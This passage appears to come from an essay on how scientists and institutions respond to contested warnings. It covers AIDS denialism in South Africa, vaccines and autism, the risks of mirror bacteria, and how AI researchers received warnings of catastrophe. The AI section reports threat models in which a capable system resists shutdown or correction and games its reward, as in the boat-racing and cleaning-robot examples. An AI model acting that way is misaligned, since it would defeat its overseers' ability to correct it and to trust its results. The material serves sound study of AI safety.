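| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment would have given each of these people another 6.7 years on average, a total of about 2.2 million years. They also estimated that a feasible programme would have prevented about 35,000 HIV infections in babies. About 60,000 babies a year caught the virus from their mothers, and a single dose of the drug nevirapine for mother and child cut the risk by 47%.

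The result depends mostly on the fourth column, which is a judgement about what was possible. The estimate of lives lost falls to 226,800 if South Africa could have reached only 40% of patients by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%, as Namibia did. Botswana reached 85%, though it had far fewer people to treat. The method also attributes the whole gap to the government, including any part caused by a shortage of clinics or staff. But the government restricted the use of nevirapine that it could have had for free, and obstructed a $72 million grant to one province, so lack of money was not the main obstacle.

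AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites a separate estimate by Nicoli Nattrass of 343,000 preventable deaths. Nattrass compared South Africa as a whole with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and provided antiretroviral drugs. The two totals agree less closely than they appear to, because Nattrass's covers a different period, 1999 to 2007. Still, two different methods both put deaths in the hundreds of thousands.

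It is harder to say how much of this Duesberg caused, because Mbeki had refused AZT before the panel met. Times Higher Education's *Unconventional thinkers or recklessly dangerous minds?* grants that there was reason for "faint doubts" about HIV treatment early in Mbeki's presidency. There was much less reason to doubt that HIV caused AIDS.

### Longino's norms

Several philosophers have proposed tests for deciding which dissenters deserve a hearing. Helen Longino, in books published in 1990 and 2002, set out four norms for a scientific community:

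- It has recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- There is uptake of criticism, which means that members change or defend their views in response to objections and do not merely repeat them.
- Members share some public standards for judging theories.
- Members have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Power and status should not decide whose criticism counts, although expertise can.

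The norms on venues and equality apply mainly to the mainstream, and AIDS researchers largely met them. Duesberg published in good journals, and in 1996 *The New York Review of Books* ran a review of his books by Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. *Nature* did less well. It printed the San Francisco study as a commentary that named Duesberg 13 times, but its editor refused to publish his reply because it contained "unanswerable rhetorical questions". Printing a short reply would have taken one page and left Duesberg without a fair complaint.

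Other philosophers have used uptake and shared standards to judge individual dissenters. Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argued in 2014 that neither test can separate good dissent from bad, and Duesberg's case supports them. If uptake only means answering objections, he passes easily, since he read the studies that contradicted him, found a mistake in one and named the evidence that would refute him. If it means giving up a view when others think they have refuted it, he fails, but so do some people who are right. Wegener, for example, kept his map when the supposed glacial deposits near Boston seemed to contradict it. He was correct, but a strict judge would have said he was refusing to accept criticism.

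Using shared standards as a test raises a similar problem. Nearly everyone, including opponents of evolution, claims to respect evidence, so a broad standard excludes hardly anyone. But a detailed standard can exclude critics who would have shown that it was faulty. Wegener had broken the rules of American geology, while Duesberg appealed to Koch's postulates, which his opponents also respected.

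In Duesberg's case, a better and narrower test is whether he held his own theory to the standard he set for its rival. In his 1993 reply he wrote that even a perfect correlation between HIV and AIDS could not prove that one caused the other, but then argued that the correlation between drugs and AIDS in the same studies confirmed his own theory. He said that final proof would require experiments on animals, but he didn't wait for them before warning people about AZT. A test of consistency would not have excluded Wegener, and it would have counted against those of his critics who demanded a mechanism for moving continents but not for sinking land bridges.

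### Tests based on harm

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a different test in 2015, with climate sceptics in mind. It is based on inductive risk, or the harm that a scientific error can cause. They argued that dissent from a hypothesis damages science if four conditions all hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
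- It protects producers from the cost of a false alarm by exposing the public to more danger.
- The producers and the people in danger are largely different.

Duesberg's denial that HIV causes AIDS clearly meets the condition about consequences. There is a good case that he violated established standards too, because he treated correlations unevenly. He also claimed that the literature contained at least 4,621 cases of AIDS without HIV. An American government survey of 230,179 people diagnosed with AIDS used a stricter definition and found only 47 who had persistently low, unexplained CD4 counts but no HIV.

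The two conditions about producers do not fit him, because he was attacking the product of the company with the most at stake, the maker of AZT. The conditions fit Mbeki's government somewhat better if we treat the state as the producer, since it avoided the cost of the drugs while patients faced the danger.

Biddle and Leuschner's test is less likely to condemn warnings than reassurances. It would not have condemned Richard Lacey's warning about BSE, because he wanted to protect the public at the beef industry's expense. For the same reason, it does not condemn Wakefield's false alarm about the measles vaccine. The test could wrongly exclude a company scientist who shows by an unfamiliar method that a feared product is safe, because she would seem to her colleagues to meet all four conditions.

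In a 2021 response to Intemann and de Melo-Martín, Boaz Miller gave three conditions for inappropriate dissent: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it demands an amount of evidence outside the accepted range. The third condition helps in judging Duesberg's dissent, because whether he met it changed over time. In 1987 a virologist could reasonably have wanted more proof that HIV was active. By the end of 1995 he would have had to reject studies of gay men, haemophiliacs, transfusion patients and newborns, and few scientists demand that much evidence before accepting the cause of any disease.

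It is hard to decide whose range to use. The clinicians who advised the WHO in 2020 might have excluded the aerosol scientists, who were right, by saying that their evidence, which came largely from physics, fell short of what clinicians normally required.

Miller also argues that when people with different backgrounds and interests agree, and several kinds of evidence support them, the likeliest explanation is that they know something. The consensus about HIV fits this description well, since French and American laboratories that competed for credit had isolated the same virus. The American consensus against continental drift fits it less well, because it consisted mostly of geologists with similar training and a shared method.

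### When a field can stop answering

None of these tests determines how long a field must keep answering someone who deserved a hearing at the start. Duesberg deserved one in 1987 and had received it by the end of 1995. Mbeki's panel then treated the question as open, although there was no new evidence in Duesberg's favour. The evidence against him had grown stronger, because doctors had found that combinations of HIV drugs worked much better than AZT alone, which made it even harder to believe that such drugs caused AIDS.

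Answering a claim in full means stating it fairly, testing it against the best available evidence, and publishing the result where anyone can find it. After that, scientists can refer people to the answer, but they should look again if someone offers new evidence, makes an argument the answer doesn't cover, or finds a mistake in it. Physicists were right to recalculate the risk from colliders when Tegmark and Bostrom found an error in the supernova argument. British officials should have reconsidered the Southwood report when a cat caught a disease like BSE in 1990. Duesberg's complaint about the mislabelled group in San Francisco deserved a correction, which he got, but the correction did not affect the main result.

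Some philosophers would let people stop engaging sooner. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people can know an argument is misleading without being able to find its flaw, as most of us do with a clever proof that 1 equals 0. He thinks they should not engage with such an argument open-mindedly, and often should not engage with it at all. This is reasonable for a doctor in 2000 who can't refute every point in one of Duesberg's papers. But it is a dangerous rule for a whole field before anyone has fully answered the argument, because the physicians who refused to wash their hands were also sure they were right.

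Public debate can persuade an audience of something false, a risk that written answers largely avoid. In *On the Perils of Engaging*, Aird (2025) imagines a dinner at which a well-prepared colleague claims that climate change is a hoax. Alex, who knows this is false, argues with him and loses. She keeps her belief, but the other guests have seen her lose, and some may reasonably change their minds. Even a draw could leave them less sure. Scientists who answer in writing can check their facts first, and they only have to get it right once. Mbeki's panel was closer to the dinner argument than to a written answer, and its audience was a whole country.

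### Vaccines and autism

US health agencies have recently reopened the question of whether vaccines cause autism, which researchers had answered many times. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. In January 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several people who blame vaccines for autism to the federal committee that coordinates autism research. A Gulf Today column calls the AIDS deniers forebears of today's anti-vaccine movement. The column doesn't show that one movement grew out of the other, but in both cases a government gave new authority to a claim that scientists had already tested.

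Anders Hviid and colleagues published one of the largest studies of the measles vaccine and autism in 2019. They followed 657,461 children born in Denmark, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were 7% less likely to be diagnosed than unvaccinated children, with a statistical uncertainty range from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. The team also separately checked children with autistic siblings, in case the vaccine harmed only those already at risk, and found no increase in autism among those vaccinated.

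This study does not rule out an increase of 1%. No study can rule out an effect of every size, so if the possibility of a very small effect were enough to reopen a question, scientists could never settle one. Someone who still suspects the measles vaccine should be able to say which children the Danish researchers missed, or why the harm would not appear in their records.

A question about a different ingredient may deserve its own answer. Some critics now blame the aluminium salts in other childhood vaccines, which Hviid's 2019 study did not test. Danish researchers examined these salts using the records of about 1.2 million children. In July 2025, four months before the CDC changed its website, they reported that children who received more aluminium did not have a higher risk of autism.

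## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, don't exist, so nobody can check claims about them against the medical records of thousands of people, as researchers could with claims about HIV and vaccines. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants around the world, and asked that nobody create them. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards creating them. Within 14 months, several funders, a UNESCO committee and the WHO had taken up the warning, a much faster response than Richard Lacey or the asteroid astronomers got.

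### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Chemists call this property chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you cannot turn one to match the other. Living things use almost entirely right-handed sugars in DNA and RNA and left-handed amino acids in proteins, and nobody knows why. A cell built from the opposite forms should work just as well, because its parts would still fit one another.

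A mirror bacterium's molecules would not fit those of other organisms. Phages, the viruses that kill more bacteria than anything else, reproduce by making a bacterium copy their genes, and a mirror bacterium could not read those genes. Amoebae might swallow it but could not digest it. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the warning, called its resistance to phages "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

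A mirror bacterium would also struggle to find food, because most natural sugars would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on them. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, therefore expect mirror *E. coli* to grow slowly rather than starve. Vaughn Cooper signed the *Science* warning, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that members of the group founded.

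Mirror bacteria might spread even if they grew slowly, because a population grows whenever its members divide faster than they die. Nobody knows the real rates, so this example uses invented numbers. Ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day, but phages and predators kill half of them, so their numbers stay level. A mirror strain doubles only once in ten days, but phages and predators don't attack it, and other causes kill 2% a day. Its numbers would grow by about 5% a day, or 60-million-fold in a year if the food lasted. If those other causes killed 8% a day, the strain would die out.

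The danger to people depends on whether the immune system can respond to mirror bacteria. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how Hand changed his mind after looking at the steps that come before antibodies are made. The body must first detect an invader, and nearly all the receptors it uses for this respond to molecules of the usual handedness. For most antibody responses, immune cells must also cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, and their enzymes would probably fail to cut mirror proteins. Some people are born unable to display such pieces. Cooper and Sweere report that at least 40% of them die despite aggressive treatment, though they admit that the comparison with mirror infection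 is imperfect.

Safeguards would offer only limited protection. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, so that it would die outside the laboratory. This might protect against accidents, but someone with moderate training could deliberately remove the safeguard.

### From research goal to warning

Warnings about mirror life date back to at least 1992. When chemists reported the first mirror-image protein that year, others wrote to *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that people should think about this before making any. Hardly anyone followed this up. Some scientists thought the mismatch between mirror and normal molecules would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and Ed Regis, proposed mirror life as a contained system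 that would not affect other life. Church later signed the 2024 warning.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The NSF then gave a group of researchers $4 million to work towards mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), though Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million. Chinese and European funders supported similar work.

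The new warning came from people who were not trying to build mirror cells. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who had already urged caution about one of his own inventions, a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations. Esvelt read about mirror life and grew worried. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised the concerns with ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he trusted, and none of them could reassure him.

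Relman and Szostak then worked with a group that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the NSF grant. The group treated the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to refute it. Adamala came to believe the danger was real, and said she was embarrassed that she had not been the one to raise it. Glass was harder to convince. When Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy visited him in early 2024, he thought the danger couldn't be real, but as they went through the arguments he began to feel ill. He realised that his 20 years of work on synthetic cells might help cause the disaster.

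The group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments, and published its article with a 299-page technical report. It asked for limited restrictions. It said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. It also said that research on individual mirror molecules should continue, because they cannot reproduce and may make good drugs. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

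### How institutions responded

In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement making much the same request. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the risks in June, and the University of Manchester hosted another meeting in September. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis that year and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

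The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the end of September. It was less independent than the German review, because the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had requested and sponsored it. One of the fund's donors is Coefficient Giving, which had paid for Esvelt's early work. Still, the organisers invited critics, and the result was not an endorsement. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists points that individual speakers made, without claiming that the others agreed. These include that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking" and that mirror molecules offer large benefits and few risks.

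UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than most and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. In February 2026 the WHO published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, which says that mirror life "could plausibly result in catastrophic harm" and offers few foreseeable benefits. It relies heavily on the *Science* article and its technical report, so it adds the WHO's authority but little new evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends international guardrails well before anyone can build a mirror organism.

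Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In late 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative found no specific policy on mirror biology at the major international private funders it was tracking, such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation.

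In July 2026 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote that governments had not yet set out a policy response or a plan for explaining the risk to the public. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised governments to be accessible and transparent, choose analogies carefully, tailor messages to each audience, and prepare for objections and mistakes. The National University of Singapore planned another international meeting for autumn 2026.

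As of late 2026, many scientists and several international bodies oppose building mirror bacteria, and no group has said it is trying to build them. But this restraint is almost entirely voluntary. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on work that would lead directly to mirror life.

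### The doubters

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He ranks them about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* also argues that fully mirrored microbes lack the metabolism to be a lasting threat, but that partly mirrored microbes could be worse.

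Cooper and Sweere answer that mirror bacteria would not have to stay as weak as the first ones. Biologists have already bred ordinary *E. coli* to feed on mirror amino acids, and mirror bacteria could adapt in the same way to natural ones. Some bacteria live on light and carbon dioxide and hardly need food from other organisms. These replies show only that Ellington's objection may fail. In the pond example, the strain takes over if 2% of it dies each day and disappears if 8% does, and no expert can yet choose between such figures with confidence.

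Other critics think the group underestimated the immune system. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported Dr Perrin's complaint that the warning should have discussed in more depth how the body could respond, how bacteria cause disease and how many drugs might help. Some researchers point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

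Some direct evidence supports this view. Anthrax bacteria surround themselves with a capsule made of a mirror-form amino acid, and a vaccine based on it produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless. But the researchers think the body would probably lose the immune responses that depend on cutting up proteins, and that relying on the remaining responses to survive would not be ideal.

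Cooper and Sweere accept that parts of the immune system would still work and that some antibiotics, including the fluoroquinolones, should kill mirror bacteria. But they say antibiotics usually need the immune system's help, and patients who lack that help can die even when doctors give them the right drug. They also think a mirror bacterium would not need toxins or any special way of invading tissue. It could get in through a cut and do harm just by growing.

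The central claim remains unproven. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", IFLScience reported. Unlike Duesberg, the doubters don't have to explain away a large body of evidence, because nobody has collected one yet.

Esvelt answers that humanity should not gamble its whole future for a small economic gain. On its own this is a poor argument, because a large enough imagined loss would justify banning almost anything. It is stronger here because the group published a detailed mechanism that specialists have failed to refute. Never building a mirror bacterium would also give up little (*C* in the formula *pL* > *C*), since chemists can already make mirror molecules without one. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can therefore still support the ban. Imperiale and Casadevall, who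 were not part of the group, list several reasons for doubt and still conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

Restricting work that stops short of a living cell would mean giving up more benefits. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemists can. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop one. He says mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that fear of them should not stop useful work on molecules. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the path from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Despite his doubts about the danger, Ellington told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

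### Testing the claim without the organism

Scientists can learn much about how a mirror bacterium would grow without building one. Chemistry works the same way if every molecule in an experiment is replaced by its mirror image, so an ordinary bacterium grows on mirror-image nutrients as well as a mirror bacterium would on ordinary ones. Researchers can therefore measure how fast *E. coli* grows in a broth of mirror nutrients, with no risk of releasing anything but ordinary *E. coli*.

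Researchers can also expose immune cells to mirror versions of bacterial molecules to see whether the cells react. Fady said this "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and some money, and his centre has listed such questions and offers grants to study them. Researchers have also begun to study drugs with computer simulations. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* supports the view that many existing antibiotics would work less well against mirror bacteria.

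Such experiments could narrow the range of plausible growth and death rates, though they cannot show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a lung. Both those who warn of the risk and those who doubt it say they want more research.

### Why people listened

It clearly helped that insiders delivered the warning. When a precaution threatens a field's work, the scientists who would lose by it usually lead the opposition, but here several of them had signed the warning. Adamala and Kay had nothing obvious to gain by calling their own project a mistake, so giving it up is good evidence that they were sincere, though weaker evidence that they were right. They knew how to build cells, so their opinion is most useful on whether someone could make a mirror bacterium. Immunologists and ecologists are better able to judge whether it would spread through a population. The sacrifice was also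 fairly small, since Adamala and Kay could go on working on ordinary synthetic cells and mirror molecules.

The long technical report gave other people something to check. The German committee could examine it within a year, and critics could say which parts they thought were weak. The Snowmass workshop on asteroids also produced a long draft, but NASA never released it, and work on the subject made little progress for years.

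Insiders with a thorough report can still fail if they ask for money. The 1992 Spaceguard Survey was a thorough report by astronomers who were insiders, but it called for $300 million, and NASA gave them almost nothing. Institutions could agree quickly with the mirror life group because they had to give up little. The group asked funders not to spend money on a project that hardly anyone was still proposing, and no company stood to lose a product, whereas warnings about AI concern a large and profitable industry. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from Glass's institute, describes interest in mirror bacteria as "currently academic".

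The request's narrow scope mattered for the same reason. Nearly everyone accepts a ban on creating mirror bacteria, but people disagree about banning mirror ribosomes, because that would stop some researchers' work and might deprive patients of a treatment. If the group had demanded in 2024 that all mirror biology end, it would probably have faced many more opponents like Zhu.

It is less clear that warning about a technology before it existed made people listen. Nobody had to close a factory or switch off a machine to heed the warning. But mirror bacteria were even further from existing in 1992, and Relman says biologists did not take the danger seriously then because it was almost entirely theoretical. The timing was better in 2024, because the components existed but the organism was still an estimated 10 to 30 years away.

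The high cost of making mirror life also helps. James Smith, who runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. Few organisations could pay that much, so funders may be able to prevent the work for now by refusing to support it. Their refusals will offer less protection if the cost falls, and Ornes reports that the UN advisers think progress on mirror molecules could lower it.

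## How AI researchers received warnings of catastrophe

AI researchers took more than forty years to formally review warnings that artificial intelligence might escape human control, whereas funders and the WHO answered biologists' warnings about mirror bacteria within 14 months. The researchers who reviewed the idea were mostly unconvinced. Yet by 2025, about one in sixteen papers at ten leading AI conferences was about safety, and several governments had set up institutes to study the risks.

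The claim is that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people might be unable to stop or correct them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument for it. As AI systems improve, they will take long series of actions towards distant goals, unsupervised. Those goals may differ from what people want, because developers often train a system by rewarding something they can measure. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

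A mistake like this does no harm in a game. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore gather resources and resist correction without malice. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence" because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Doubters reply that AI systems are tools with no goals of their own, or that people can always turn them off.

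### From Good's article to the AAAI panel

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published the best-known early version of the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wrote little about how to make the machine that docile, and he thought humanity's survival depended on building it soon.

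In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about a machine more intelligent than humans. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless it was deliberately made safe, and the institute began working on how to do that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their supporters mostly argued on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started, but few AI researchers read these discussions.

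In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI as president of AAAI, the field's leading American scientific society. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent sceptics. Nobody on the list came from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's.

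The panel talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Some members presented the panel's conclusions that July at IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009), according to the conference programme. In August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

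Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but members agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, to help work out how likely it was. By contrast, geologists in the 1920s who doubted continental drift rarely thought any part of the idea was worth pursuing.

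The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not give that explanation, and comes closest when it remarks that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect a danger later, not to rule it out. The panel was readier to act early on a more familiar threat. It recommended research on criminals and hostile governments using AI in malicious software, although it knew of no case of this.

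In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, seemed "too alarmist". However, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the origin of the long-running Stanford project of that name to the panel's work.

### A bestseller, its critics and a list of problems

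Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the arguments together in 2014 and became a bestseller. The same year, Stuart Russell, an established AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, summarized the main worry. He wrote that with a very capable machine, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His objection was mainly about timing. In 2016, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later, and 25% said never.

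Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", though he had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a reply that someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and worry about it now. By Etzioni's own figures, three-quarters of the fellows thought it would come eventually.

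In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI to a meeting in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to an open letter, eventually signed by thousands, that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction or ask anyone to stop work. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

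*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave such teams something to work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, describe how it turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. It identifies five problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
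- **Reward hacking:** its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** people don't have time to check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could study all five problems on existing systems and publish the results, whether or not they believed in superintelligence. Prusiner's search for the scrapie agent had the same advantage. But this also makes the number of researchers who joined harder to interpret, because the paper's stated subject was "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by poor design, and people can work on that for a whole career without expecting a catastrophe.

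### What AI researchers told surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of three rounds.

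| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 19 points over these seven years, although the typical researcher did not come to think disaster more likely. Only 167 people answered the question about safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

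Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, some measures of concern fell. The share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more dropped from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate dropped from 14% to 9%. Yet over the same period, the year by which researchers gave such machines an even chance of existing moved up from 2060 to 2047.

These percentages are much less reliable than the odds astronomers give for an asteroid impact. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

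The average also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first of these questions, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Wording affected predictions about timing even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the chance did not reach 50% until 2116.

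Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 sample might lean towards alarmists. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried people volunteering in large numbers. By contrast, people who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began.

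But Grace's reply strengthens another criticism. Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel, complained that people answer such questions without careful analysis. If researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure can't reflect much analysis. AI Impacts claims only that the figure disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

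The worry looks much rarer when researchers are asked what worries them most. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 4,260. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% the problem of aligning and controlling AI. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) or hype (5%). Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

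O'Donovan and colleagues see this finding as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not how many take it seriously, because someone may put the chance at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. No single worry reached 11%. The response rate was also low, at 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were only about 4% of those invited.

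O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general human-level AI. All these surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Did the sceptics know the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether AI experts knew the ideas they were rejecting. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. For the alignment problem, the question of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, 33% knew at most the name.

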